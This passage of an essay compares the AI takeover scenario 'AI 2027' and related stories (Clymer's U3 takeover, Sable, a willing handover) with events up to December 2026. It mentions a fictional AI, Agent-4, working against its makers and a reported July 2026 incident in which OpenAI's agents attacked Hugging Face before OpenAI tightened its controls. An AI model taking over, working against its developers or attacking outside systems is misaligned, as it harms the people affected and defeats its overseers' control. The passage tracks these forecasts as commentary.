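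Clymer's timeline has proved less accurate. Its two years, counted from early 2025, end in early 2027, but in December 2026 the *AI 2027* team was still waiting for the first AI that could replace human researchers, a stage that U3 passes well before it takes over. The stories of Sable and the willing handover have no dates to check.

Nearly all these checks concern how fast AI improves, the part of *AI 2027* that could be extrapolated from trends. The political events in the scenario have hardly begun. So far, the real warnings have come earlier than the fictional ones. In the story, the public first hears of an AI working against its makers in October 2027, while OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were far clumsier than Agent-4, which never leaves its data centre. OpenAI tightened its controls and kept developing AI. The next big event in the story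 is China's theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, and the committee votes eight months later.
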